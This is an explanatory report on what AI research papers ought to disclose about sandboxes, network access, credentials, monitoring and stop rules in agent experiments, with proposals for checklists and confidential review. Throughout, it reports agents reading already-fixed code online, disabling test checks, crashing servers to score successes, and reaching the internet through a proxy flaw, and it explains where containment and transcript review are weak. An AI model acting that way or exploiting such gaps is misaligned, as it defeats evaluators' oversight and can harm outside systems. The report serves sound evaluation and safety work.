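# Reporting standards for containment details in agentic AI research papers

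## What containment details are, and what a reporting standard asks for

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, which let it take actions such as opening files, executing code, logging in to accounts and sending requests to other computers. Researchers who experiment on agents put limits around them. They run an agent's commands in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep those commands away from other systems. They set permissions that determine which tools, files, accounts, credentials and network destinations the agent may use. They also monitor the agent's actions during or after the run, using people or software that can raise an alarm or stop the agent. A paper's containment details are its descriptions of the sandbox, permissions and monitoring.

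These details can affect the result, since an agent that can look up an answer will tend to score higher than one that has to work it out. They also matter to people outside the laboratory. In 2026, agents under test took out-of-scope actions (ones the experimenters had not authorised) against real websites and companies. But no shared standard specifies which containment details authors should disclose.

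### A bug-fixing experiment

In SWE-bench Verified, an agent must repair real bugs from the history of open-source programs. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) notes that OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it because of contamination. But the benchmark's mechanics are simple, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) documented its own runs unusually well in late 2025.

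Software called the harness runs this kind of experiment. It supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory, and handles retries. It starts a container, an isolated set of files and processes on a computer, with a copy of the faulty program inside, and sends the model a description of the fault. The model responds with a command, such as one to list the files in a folder. The harness runs the command in the container and returns the output to the model, which then chooses its next command. This repeats until the model submits a repair or reaches a limit. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum step counts, cost ceilings and timeouts among the usual limits. Finally, the harness runs tests that the agent has not seen to determine whether the repair passes.

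The model runs outside the container. In Inspect, the open-source testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the harness also stays outside and sends commands in, according to UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that only the work a tool explicitly sends to the sandbox runs there. The rest of a custom tool's code runs alongside the harness, with the same access.

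CAISI gave its agents internet access so that they could install the software packages a task required. In two cases, OpenAI's o3 model used that access to find a newer version of the program, in which the fault had already been fixed, and read the answer there. The model did not break into anything; its access was broader than package installation required. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, puts the effect on scores at 0.1% of runs, as a lower bound. The effect can be larger. When Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, compared its standard harness with a strict one, the pass rate of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 fell from 91% to 82%. According to *Coding or Cheating?*, the strict harness blocked access to the program's version history and the web. Cursor found such shortcuts far more common in newer models, though less so in OpenAI's GPT series.

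Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that let a program act on somebody's behalf. The harness needs a credential to call the model, but the agent's commands do not. On Hawk, the platform where the evaluation group METR runs tests, the harness reaches the model through an intermediary program, with a short-lived token instead of the model provider's key. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* explains that the sandbox holds no model key.

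CAISI monitored its agents after they had run, using a language model to search the stored transcripts for cheating and people to check what it found. Other experimenters watch live. Zhou and colleagues distinguish approval before each consequential action, review afterwards, and triggers that halt the agent when a specific risk signal appears. An author could write "we monitored the agents" about any of these, although review afterwards cannot prevent the actions it examines.

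While working through its logs, CAISI also realised that other groups ran the same benchmark without internet access. It learned this from transcripts those groups had posted, because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting, according to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. The published scores alone would not have shown this.

### Isolation and network access

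UK AISI classifies isolation along three axes: the tools an agent may call, the barrier between the sandbox and its host computer, and the network. An experiment can be strict on one axis and loose on another, so a reader learns little from the word "sandbox" alone.

The barrier between a sandbox and its host depends largely on the kernel, the core of an operating system, because code that takes over a kernel controls everything that runs on it. An ordinary container keeps files and processes apart but shares the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel could expose the whole machine and every other experiment on it. Some researchers put gVisor, a program that imitates a kernel, between the container and the host's kernel. An attack written for the host's kernel then reaches the imitation instead, as METR's *Isolation Levels* describes. A virtual machine gives each sandbox its own kernel,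 which Kubernetes' *Agent Sandbox*, the documentation of a tool for running many sandboxes, recommends for highly untrusted code. An escape would then have to go through the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical computer among several virtual ones. If each experiment runs on separate hardware, an agent that takes over the machine finds only its own experiment there, but separate hardware does not secure the machine's network connection or any passwords stored on it.

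Stronger containment can limit the hardware a task can use and slow programs down. None of METR's hardened options can pass a graphics processor through to the sandbox, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container. For untrusted code, METR advises compensating with no internet access, closer monitoring and human approval, or using dedicated machines. On METR's more closely logged settings, each program has to wait until the system has recorded its start. In METR's test, a loop that started about 410 programs a second without the wait started about 35 with it. Researchers therefore have ordinary reasons to choose a weaker barrier. Inspect even offers a sandbox type called "local", which runs commands on the researcher's own file system with no sandbox.

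Network access takes four main forms.

| Form | How it works | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | The container has no route to the internet | Tools that run outside the container; answers left among the task's files |
| Approved destinations only | Network rules admit a short list of named sites | Whatever the agent can send to those sites or fetch from them |
| Through a proxy | A program outside the sandbox relays requests, and can refuse some, log them and attach credentials | Flaws in the proxy; data that a permitted request carries out |
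| Open | The agent can reach any public address | Every public system, and every account whose credentials the agent finds |

An agent can reach the web even when its container is offline, because some model providers run web search or code execution on their own servers, where the sandbox's network rules don't apply. METR tells its users to treat switching on such a tool as granting network access. A paper might truthfully state that its containers had no network while its agents were reading the web. Allowing only approved destinations has a similar weakness, because the package index an agent needs for a legitimate installation may also hold a newer release that contains the fix. CAISI has since moved its coding tests fully offline, and in cybersecurity tests it allows package installation and a list of specific sites. OpenAI (2026) reported in July that its models had reached the internet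 through a previously unknown flaw in a proxy.

### Why evaluators loosen the limits

Evaluators choose some of the riskiest settings deliberately. A model that does not attack a test server gets the same score whether it is unable or unwilling to do so. To measure the model's full ability, evaluators use what *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) calls a pre-mitigation model, which has no safety measures and refuses no request. Such a version does not always exist, because a developer may train a model to refuse requests while training it in everything else. The developer then has to make a "helpful-only" model for the test.

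Developers also add classifiers to their public products, which are separate programs that flag or block dangerous requests. OpenAI turned off its production classifiers in the test it described in July to estimate maximal ability. In *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes classifiers as probabilistic controls, which lower an attacker's success rate. It contrasts them with deterministic controls such as sandboxing and network rules. Without classifiers, containment depends mostly on the deterministic controls.

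The sandbox's restrictions may be loose as well. According to OpenAI (2026), whose model took part, UK AISI enabled live internet access in a cybersecurity test in July 2026 so that its agents could download tools as a real attacker would. CAISI accepts that full access is sometimes the most realistic condition for measuring the upper limit of a model's ability. A model with few safeguards may therefore run in a sandbox with internet access. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) asks for a tested protocol for evaluations with modified safeguards, covering containment, oversight, audit and the conditions for stopping. A paper that describes the sandbox but not the state of the safeguards gives readers only part of what they need to judge the risk.

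### Reporting, conduct and verification

A reporting guideline is an agreed list of what authors must report about how they did a study, while a rule of conduct covers how to do the study. For example, a guideline might require authors to state whether the agent had internet access, where a rule of conduct might forbid that access. Authors who left network access unrestricted and said so in the methods section would fully meet the guideline. NIST AI 800-2, a draft US guide to benchmark evaluations, covers both kinds of advice in separate sections, one on running evaluations and one on analysing and reporting the results, according to CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

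Proposals for reporting containment details have begun to appear. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes that every agent evaluation describe its harness and state its network access, its credentials and whether it affected other people or live resources. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) has a field for sandboxing and containment, but it catalogues deployed products, not experiments. NAAIMES (2026), an international best-practice document on testing AI systems, leaves sandbox configuration to other publications.

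A reporting guideline can exist without having much effect. A journal endorses a guideline by recommending it to authors, and enforces it by checking papers against the required items and returning those that fall short. Compliance is the share of required items that published papers report, and measuring it requires reading the papers.

An intended setting is how the researchers meant to configure an environment, while a verified setting is how a test showed it to be. The two can differ without anyone noticing. For example, if a researcher gives Inspect no configuration file for its containers, Inspect generates one that blocks the network. A custom file, perhaps supplied only to raise a memory limit, replaces the generated one entirely. Unless the custom file repeats the line that blocks the network, the container will normally have outbound internet access, and the researcher may write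 in good faith that the agents worked offline. Misconfiguration does occur in practice. OpenAI reported that in 2026 tests by the security company Irregular, models had internet access despite instructions stating that they had none.

METR advises users to read back the final network rules before a sensitive run, because Hawk does not yet check them automatically or probe for escapes. An experimenter could also attempt a forbidden connection from inside the sandbox and record that it failed. Such tests need some care because gVisor imitates certain interfaces, which makes them look dangerously open. METR advises judging by whether the agent reached the host. The statement "The agents had no internet access" may describe either the intended setup or a test result, and a guideline has to specify which one it requires.

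### Where agent research appears

Reviewers assess conference papers and journal articles, and a programme chair or an editor can ask for changes or reject the paper. Researchers post preprints on a public server, which may screen them for topic and form but does not peer-review them. A system card is a developer's own report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, usually published at release, and the developer decides what goes into it. Incident reports, such as OpenAI's in July and August 2026, come from the organisations involved, often as posts on their own websites. Much of the useful detail about containment appears outside conferences and journals. For example, CAISI's account of cheating is on a research blog, and METR's is in a software manual.

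Many papers pass through more than one of these channels. A preprint may circulate for months before a conference reviewer sees the manuscript, so the reviewer's request for missing containment details comes too late for people who have already read it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* suggests keeping company previews visibly separate from peer-reviewed evidence. This separation would help readers weigh a claim, but it would not give anyone the power to demand a missing detail.

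### Three views of what to disclose

Some think every methods section should include a fixed list of containment details, so that any reader can compare experiments and spot a weak arrangement. Supporters of controlled disclosure would give the sensitive details only to vetted reviewers and put a summary in the public paper, because an exact account of a sandbox might help someone defeat it. Others would rely on controls that outsiders have tested and inspected. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), for example, suggests that assessors test live how easily an agent can escape a developer's sandbox.

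The choice between them depends more on facts than on principle. It is unclear whether fuller reporting would have exposed the failures of 2026, some of which seem to have surprised the people running the tests. It is also unclear whether checklists change what authors write, though medicine has long experience with CONSORT, the guideline for clinical trials, and ARRIVE, its counterpart for animal experiments. The danger of disclosure depends on how much an attacker, or a later model, would gain from reading a methods section. Somebody would also have to enforce a standard in a field where researchers publish much of their work without going through an editor.

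## The case for a fixed list of details in every methods section

Supporters of a fixed list note that chemists report the temperature of a reaction because the result may depend on it, and argue that an agent's result may likewise depend on its sandbox, permissions and monitoring. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* attributes every result to a whole system, S = (M, H, E, U), made up of the model M, the harness H, the environment E, and the user or institution U that gives the agent its authority. Containment details are mostly facts about H and E, since the harness handles credentials and the environment determines which actions are possible. Researchers who keep the model but change H or E are running a different experiment. The review gives the example of SWE-agent, where changing the special commands a model uses to find and edit a program's files can change the results even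 if the model stays the same.

Safety findings depend on containment at least as much as scores do. Suppose researchers report that their agent never attacked an outside computer. If its container had no route to the internet, the agent could not have attacked one, and readers learn almost nothing about how it would behave with a connection. The environment can also make a failure look like a success. Agents in CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench have to exploit a known software flaw, but Hamin and Edelman found that at least 4.8% of runs were counted as successes because the agent had crashed the target server instead. A reader who didn't know the server could fail this way would take those runs as evidence of hacking skill.

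A fixed list is better than letting authors report whatever they consider relevant, because relevance often becomes clear later. SWE-bench's public repository holds logs of the runs behind its leaderboard. CAISI recounts that after people discovered that agents could find answers in a program's version history, others went back through those logs to see how much the loophole had affected the rankings. Authors choosing which details to report beforehand would probably not have mentioned version history. With a fixed list, all authors are expected to report the same facts, even if they see no reason to.

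People outside the laboratory have a separate claim to the information. An agent with internet access can overload the server or enter the account of someone who never agreed to take part. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* treats such people separately because they can suffer the consequences without having delegated anything, so they need their own routes to notice, complaint and remedy. They can hardly use those routes without knowing what the agent was able to reach, so a confidential file for reviewers would not help them much.

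Another argument comes from how standards develop. Before an industry can agree on a standard, its members need to know what each of them currently does and how well it works. For this reason, Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, wants companies and outside investigators to publish as much as they can of their underlying evidence about the risk that humanity loses control of AI systems. Cotra, who helped write METR's report on one of the 2026 incidents, thinks much of the talk about "verifying" safety claims is premature because companies' claims are too vague for anyone to verify.

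Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could copy and test each other's methods. They now learn about these mainly from public papers and reports, because competitors find it legally and socially hard to share details in private. Outside scientists could join the discussion. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they gain much less than employees do from moving fast, so they would probably balance speed and safety differently. The public could judge how well evaluators did their investigations, which a verdict alone doesn't show.

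Cotra's reasoning is about companies and their investigators, but it applies fairly well to methods sections, since nobody can propose a sensible norm for network access in agent experiments without knowing what researchers do now. It supports a fixed list less well. Cotra wants investigators to form hypotheses and find creative ways to test them, and no list can specify those in advance, so a list would be a minimum. Cotra also accepts limits on what is reported. METR's report, for example, had an appendix on methods but left out the investigators' prompts and code.

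### What developers and researchers disclose now

No survey seems to have counted containment details across agent papers. The closest measurements cover commercial products, AI companies and the release of research code.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 products as of the end of 2025, with eight safety fields for each. Its annotators found no public information for 135 of the 240 fields. Nine products had documented sandboxing or virtual machines, and 20 had a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Four products that act autonomously had no documented stop control. Twelve offered no monitoring of use, or only a notice when a user reached a limit. The annotators gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 offered substantive comments.

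These figures measure documentation, so some of the other 21 products may well run in sandboxes. The annotators wrote "none" where they had confirmed that a feature was absent and "none found" where they had no public information. When a methods section doesn't mention a sandbox, readers can't tell whether there was no sandbox or the paper just didn't report it.

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers had rewritten many indicators and added new companies, but some companies did stop publishing facts they had published before. Three indicators measure whether a company releases the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its tests of capabilities, risks and safeguards.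 Companies often gave too little detail to make this possible. None of the 100 indicator titles mentions sandboxes or network access.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index provides some support for fixed lists. In 2024 its organisers began asking companies to submit reports against the indicators, and the companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. Wan and colleagues found that in 2025 the companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those that did not, though this may be because more open companies are more willing to write reports.

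The evidence on research papers is thinner. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out parts of scientific research. The developers of 83% had released code, but those of only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces (records of what the agent did) needed to reproduce a run. Code may show how the sandbox was meant to be set up, but not which setting was verified. Ding and colleagues also cite an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi, which found that agent evaluations often omit details of the harness.

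In *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026. They concluded that the field has built agents that can act, but not agents with bounded authority or auditable behaviour. They also observe that final task success, which many papers report, does not show whether an agent stayed within its scope or respected its permissions. Security agents may scan networks or run exploits, so one might have expected security researchers to be the most careful about these limits.

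The case for a list therefore depends on an inference from neighbouring fields. Somebody could check that inference with modest effort by sampling agent papers and recording which of the items below each one reports.

### Existing proposals

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* contains the closest thing to a standard. It asks every agent evaluation to report six objects:

1. The exact model, with its settings for generating text and its reasoning budget.
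2. The harness, including prompts, memory, tools, retries, subagents and verifiers.
3. The environment's reset conditions, network access and credentials, and whether the agent affected other people or live resources.
4. Separate counts of outcomes that the agent attempted, technically completed, completed within policy, and completed with outside verification.
5. Repeated trials, costs, delays, how often people intervened, and how severe the failures were.
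6. An archive of action traces, subject to privacy and security.

The third object covers much of containment in one sentence. The fourth matters too, because an agent that reaches its goal by breaking a rule would count as a success in most score tables. But the proposal is brief and doesn't specify how much to say about each object, so an author could satisfy "network access" with the word "restricted".

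*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is more detailed but narrower. It is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its eight authors, from organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Their checklist has six headings, from the threat a test addresses to the interpretation of its results. It covers which safety mitigations were active during testing and how many runs the evaluators conducted. It has no item on sandboxes or network access, probably because version 1 focuses on question-and-answer benchmarks, which give the model little to act on.

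STREAM's format may be more useful here than its items. A report fills in one set of items if people graded the answers and another if a model did, so nobody has to work through irrelevant ones. McCaslin and colleagues supply example answers and a three-page template. They call the standard "version 1", expect to revise it, and state that it addresses only the quality of reporting, not of the tests. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, they suggest that an independent body see it and vouch for it in the report.

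CAISI released NIST AI 800-2, the draft US guide, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. Its voluntary practices cover agents as well as plain language models, but only in automated benchmark tests, so they would not apply to a paper about agents that spend a week on an open-ended project. For sandbox configuration, *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and an older METR protocol, among other sources.

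METR's protocol is for measuring whether a model could cause harm by acting on its own. METR asks evaluators to repeat the tasks and track confidence intervals, because success can vary a lot between runs even with the same agent and prompt. It also asks that a person read the transcript of every run that scored below the maximum and work out why. The problems it tells evaluators to look for include memorised answers, faulty tasks, and bugs in the agent's code or infrastructure. These are mostly problems that might make a score misleading, and they don't include an agent's effects on outside systems.

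### A list of ten items

Together, these documents support most of a containment checklist, though none is itself a checklist. The parts without direct support from any source are inferences from how agent experiments work.

1. Isolation. Authors should name the barrier between the sandbox and its host, such as an ordinary container or a virtual machine, and say whether each run started from a clean copy. The six-object proposal asks for reset conditions. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, include execution sandboxes among the basic parts of an agent system. That authors should name the type of barrier is an inference from how much the types differ in strength.

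2. Network access, and how the authors verified it. The six-object proposal supports the first half. So does the late discovery by CAISI that other groups had run SWE-bench Verified offline. The verification half is an inference from the gap between intended and verified settings. One sentence would do: what somebody tried to reach from inside the sandbox, when, and what happened. Such a test cannot prove that no route exists, but it would catch the commonest mistake, a connection that nobody meant to leave open. The statement should also cover search tools that run on the model provider's servers.

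3. Tools and permissions. The list should include what the agent could change as well as what it could use. In at least 0.2% of CAISI's SWE-bench Verified runs, agents passed by disabling checks in the tests. The six-object proposal asks for the tools. CAISI wants the makers of each benchmark to document what an agent should have access to, which would let authors report only their departures from it.

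4. Credentials and shared services. Authors should state whose accounts the agent could use, what those accounts allowed and when the access expired, without printing the credentials. The six-object proposal names credentials, and Qi and colleagues recommend restricting each one to what the task requires. Shared services, such as a package store or a database that many sandboxes use, are an inferred addition. They belong here because a sandbox with no internet access can still affect any system it shares with others.

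5. Contact between runs. This item is wholly inferred. If one agent can leave a file on a shared service and a later agent can read it, the second run may succeed because of the first. The runs also stop being separate pieces of evidence, which affects the calculation further on.

6. What the model was told. An action is out of scope only in relation to what the experimenters authorised, so readers need the wording of the rules. CAISI found that its prompts for one set of security puzzles had not told models to avoid looking up the answers online. For CVE-Bench, its prompt had the opposite fault and barred agents from downloading a program's source code, which a human researcher would normally inspect. It has since rewritten both. Whether the prompt mentioned monitoring is also worth a clause, since a model may behave differently if it expects someone to be watching.

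7. Safeguards that the researchers disabled. STREAM supports this directly. Authors should say whether they used the public model or a version with weaker refusals, and whether the provider's classifiers were on.

8. Monitoring. Authors should say whether anyone watched live, how many runs people read afterwards, and how they chose them. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that there were too many transcripts for people to read them all. Other groups will face the same problem, and CAISI encourages evaluators to share their review methods when they report agent results. The choice of transcripts can matter as much as the number. Under METR's protocol, nobody has to read a run that earned full marks, yet the cheating that CAISI counted occurred in successful runs.

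9. The stop rule, and who held it. A paper should state what would have halted the experiment, who could halt it, and whether anyone did. Qi and colleagues recommend channels for alerts, approval and takeover with defined roles, and the six-object proposal asks how often people intervened. The rest is inferred. A rule without a named role is weak, because if everyone assumes that a colleague is on duty, nobody is. The role is enough for the paper, and the person's name can stay out of it.

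10. Out-of-scope actions and effects on others. The six-object proposal asks whether other people or live resources were affected, and how severe the failures were. Two further requirements are inferences: authors should define an out-of-scope action before they start reading, and they should report a zero explicitly, together with the number of runs in which they looked.

### One study, reported in two ways

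In a hypothetical study, researchers give an agent 20 program-repair tasks and run it ten times on each. A short account of the containment might read as follows.

> We ran 200 trials in a secure sandbox with restricted internet access. The agent had standard coding tools. We monitored all trials and observed no unsafe behaviour.

All of this could be true of a careful experiment or a careless one. "Restricted" might mean one permitted address or the whole web apart from a few blocked sites. "Monitored" might mean that a researcher watched every command, or that a computer saved logs that nobody opened. The last sentence would be true even if the authors hadn't looked. A fuller account might read:

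> We ran the agent ten times on each of 20 tasks (200 runs) and started a new virtual machine for every run. The agent could run commands and edit any file in the machine except the scoring tests. We switched off the model provider's web search. Network rules allowed connections only to our own package mirror, which held no release later than the faulty one. Before the first run and after the last, we tried to reach ten other addresses from inside a machine, and every attempt failed. The machines held no credentials. All runs used the same mirror, but agents could not write to it, and no machine could reach another. The prompt (Appendix A) told the agent to use only the mirror and did not mention monitoring. The model was the public version, with its usual safeguards on. During the runs, a program would have alerted the researcher on duty if a machine connected to any address other than the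 mirror. That researcher could stop every run and had instructions to do so after any alert, but there were no alerts. Afterwards, two of us read a random sample of 40 transcripts, and nobody read the other 160. We counted as out of scope any attempt to reach another address, obtain a credential or change the scoring tests. We found no such attempts and no effects on anyone outside the study.

This version takes about 225 words and covers all ten items. It contains no password or address, and nothing in it would be much use to an attacker. Readers can also see a weakness that wasn't visible in the short account. The alarm covered successful connections in all 200 runs, but an agent's failed attempts to reach an address, or any attempts to alter the tests, would appear only in its transcript, and the researchers read a fifth of the transcripts.

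### How much a count of zero shows

How much a reader can conclude from a count of zero depends on how many transcripts the researchers read. If each run has the same probability *p* of containing an out-of-scope action, the chance of finding none in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate the researchers would have found at least one case more than 95% of the time. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

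If the researchers had read all 200 transcripts and found no unsafe behaviour, the 95% upper bound on its rate would be about 1.5%. They read only 40, so they can only claim a bound of about 7.2%. Readers of the short account may assume the lower figure, because it reports 200 trials and no unsafe behaviour.

Reading all 200 runs instead of a random sample of 40 makes a difference at the rates evaluators have seen. Hamin and Edelman give lower bounds for successful cheating that range from 0.1% of runs to 4.8% on CVE-Bench. If out-of-scope actions occurred in 4.8% of runs, a sample of 40 would contain none about 14% of the time, while 200 runs would almost always include at least one. At 0.3%, the rate CAISI found for online answers to security puzzles, even 200 runs would contain no case more than half the time. Reading all 200 runs can therefore rule out common misbehaviour but not rare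 misbehaviour.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but in the invented study they may not be, because the agent attempted each task ten times. If it cheats on one attempt at a task, it may cheat on all ten. In the extreme case, where every attempt at a task goes the same way, the 200 runs amount to 20 observations and the bound is about 15%, even if somebody reads all 200. Contact between runs could have a similar effect. Readers therefore need the number of tasks as well as the number of runs.

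The bound also assumes that the reader notices every out-of-scope action. Someone who notices only half of them learns as much from 200 transcripts as a perfect reader learns from 100, so the bound doubles to 3%. The 40 transcripts must also be a random sample. If the researchers had read only the failures, as METR's protocol requires, they could say little about the successes.

Automated reading can narrow the gap if authors report how well it works. Suppose a language model screens the 160 transcripts that nobody read, also finds nothing, and is known to catch a share *s* of out-of-scope actions. The bound becomes roughly 3/(40 + 160*s*). If *s* is one half, the bound falls from 7.5% to 2.5%. If the authors don't know *s*, readers can't tell where the bound lies between 1.5% and 7.5%. Researchers can estimate *s* by having people check the screener on transcripts that contain known cases.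 CAISI already stores its human reviewers' judgments for reuse in validating automated review. It also found that its reviewers became more reliable when it told them the intended solution and gave them examples of what to look for, so *s* will depend on the instructions as well as the model.

### A core for every paper

An obvious objection is that ten items are too many. Much agent research consists of modest experiments in which a model edits files in a container, and authors who have to write a page about containment each time may start pasting in the same paragraph. Conditional questions like STREAM's could help. Every paper could answer a short core of questions, and authors would answer more only if their experiment carried a higher risk. A study would count as high-risk if the agent had open internet access or real credentials, if the researchers had disabled safeguards, or if the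 task involved attacking computer systems or dealing with people outside the study.

| Subject | Core for every paper | Additions for high-risk papers |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Type of barrier; whether each run started clean | Software versions and reset procedure |
| Network | What the agent could reach; the result of one connection test | Types of permitted destination; dates and scope of the tests |
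| Permissions | Tools; whether the agent had real credentials | Owner, limits and expiry of each account; shared services; contact between runs |
| Instructions and safeguards | Whether the usual safeguards were on | Full wording of the rules; which safeguards were off, and why |
| Monitoring | Live or afterwards; number of runs that people read | Method of sampling; the screener's catch rate; the stop rule and who held it |
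| Out-of-scope actions | Number found, and in how many runs | Severity; effects on others; whether the researchers informed them |

The core would take most authors six or seven sentences. It includes a connection test even for studies that seem low-risk, because authors who wrongly believe that their sandbox is offline will also classify their study as low-risk. If the test were required only for dangerous experiments, they would skip it and might not discover the mistake. CAISI's coding tests would have looked routine to most people, but their agents had internet access. For the same reason, the item "whether the agent had real credentials" should describe what was actually in the sandbox, including any password that a researcher left there by accident.

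The core list requires authors to report how many transcripts they read, but it doesn't set a minimum. A minimum would be a rule of conduct, and a small laboratory might not be able to meet it. Authors who had read none could comply by writing "none", and readers would then know that their claim of "no unsafe behaviour" had little support.

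## The case for giving sensitive details only to reviewers

The invented study was low-risk, since a public model fixed bugs on machines that held no credentials. Suppose instead that a company tests an unreleased model with its refusals removed, on a platform it will use again next month. A complete answer to the same ten items might include the version of every program in the sandbox, the address of the proxy and the threshold that triggers an alarm. Supporters of controlled disclosure would give these details only to reviewers.

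The most familiar worry is that intruders can look up the known flaws in any software version that a paper lists. A paper can also expose a vendor, such as a cloud company, by publicising a weakness that the vendor hasn't fixed yet. The newest worry is that the web text used to train AI models may include details of how researchers contained and watched earlier models.

### Three tiers of disclosure

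The most developed scheme covers safety claims in general, so applying it to containment details is an inference. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose it for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They object to an "evidential inversion" in which researchers publish the code and data behind a routine image-recognition result, but often publish only a summary score when they claim that a powerful model is safe enough to release.

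Their rules would apply when a paper argues that such a model is fit for release, falls below some threshold of danger or is adequately safeguarded. They would not apply to a benchmark score reported without such an argument. They would also cover any paper that reports a test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking, whatever the result, so that authors could not avoid the rules by playing down their findings. Authors would then choose one of three tiers for each claim.

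| Tier | When it applies | What the authors must provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data or a stand-in for it, the exact model version, and instructions for rerunning the test | As much as any ordinary empirical result |
| Controlled | Publication would add material risk, but reviewers can see the evidence in confidence | Private access for a panel or approved auditors; a public summary, reasons for the redactions, and a statement of what the reviewers examined | Strong but qualified conclusions |
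| Restricted | Even confidential review is not feasible | A public statement of the claim and of why neither other tier is possible | Context only, never a case for release |

The public tier is the default. In the restricted tier, authors must limit their claims to what the evidence others can examine supports, which Vishwarupe and colleagues call "right-scaling". Authors may still describe what they observed, but may not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are adequate. NeurIPS would not accept a paper as an empirical safety paper if its main result depends on restricted evidence.

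An invented submission in their appendix shows how one paper can use all three tiers. Its first claim is that a model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts about weapons, which the authors submit to the panel. The second is about a public test that anyone can rerun. The third is that incidents did not appear to escalate over 90 days of monitoring. Nobody outside can check this, so the authors offer it only as background. The panel accepts the first claim with caveats, including that the authors never ran the model in an agent harness, so the result doesn't cover its use as an agent.

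Authors would submit an inventory of their claims. For each claim, they would name the evidence a reader needs, request a tier and list the main uncertainties. They would also state which version of the model they tested, what software surrounded it, and whether the test ran offline, in live use or in a protected copy of the live system. If this scope statement were missing or vague, the claim would count as limited in scope, even if all the evidence were public. The scope statement would describe the test environment but not containment, since authors would not have to explain what kept an agent inside that environment.

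Vishwarupe and colleagues would introduce the scheme over three years:

- In the first year, NeurIPS adds five questions to its author checklist. Ordinary reviewers check that the inventory and scope statements are present and coherent, and the conference needs no secure facilities.
- In the second, a panel of five to seven people reviews confidential evidence for at most five papers per cycle. They work in a secure environment that an outside institution runs, and they may not keep copies. For each paper they publish a statement of 200 to 500 words. The expected cost is 40 to 60 hours of panel time per paper.
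- In the third, accepted papers carry a label (Publicly Reproducible, Confidentially Reviewed or Restricted Claim), and sanctions begin.

The sanctions escalate. Authors who justify their tier poorly are asked to revise. If the panel decides that the evidence could safely be public and the authors still refuse to release it, the conference treats the claim as weaker in its summary review and the paper carries the Restricted Claim label. Authors who asked for confidential review in bad faith face rejection without further review, and the conference's senior programme committee takes up the case. The second sanction may not deter much, because a company that cares more about its secrets than its standing at NeurIPS could accept the label.

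The plan is also inconsistent about who may sit on the panel. Its main text admits only unaffiliated academics and staff of national AI safety institutes, while an appendix adds researchers from independent evaluators such as METR. The difference matters because the field is small, and the people best able to judge a sandbox have often worked with the company that built it.

### Two precedents

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) also has three levels, but it sorts pieces of information rather than claims. Its public level covers the research question, an outline of the methods, the models tested, the main findings and limitations. Trusted networks, which include government agencies, other developers and selected researchers, may also see the detailed methods and full threat models. Specific vulnerabilities, training data and private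 datasets go only to those who need them to act, such as the developer.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ask authors to publish details by default and to justify anything they hold back, whereas the Forum shares information more widely only when it is highly confident that this will do no harm. For many containment details, there is little evidence that publication is either harmful or safe, so the default would decide whether they appear in print.

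The Forum also lets the level depend on the result. For example, it considers naming the tested model good practice unless the test found a serious weakness that somebody could exploit. This is sensible for security, but readers could learn more about the tests that went well than about those that went badly. As a partial counterweight, the brief mentions that some experts want more openness whenever a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But it doesn't require developers to make weaker claims when they keep the evidence private. Its most useful idea for containment may be that developers can share a vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

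Computer-science conferences have some experience with checking material confidentially. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, has badges for papers whose artefacts (code, data and similar material) pass an inspection. According to the guidelines of FSE, a software-engineering conference, authors can earn the "Artifacts Evaluated" badge without making anything public, provided that reviewers get access. At ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, authors can earn this badge and the one for public availability independently. In 2021 POPL, a conference on programming languages, told reviewers not to publicise or keep any part of an artefact, so authors could submit proprietary files.

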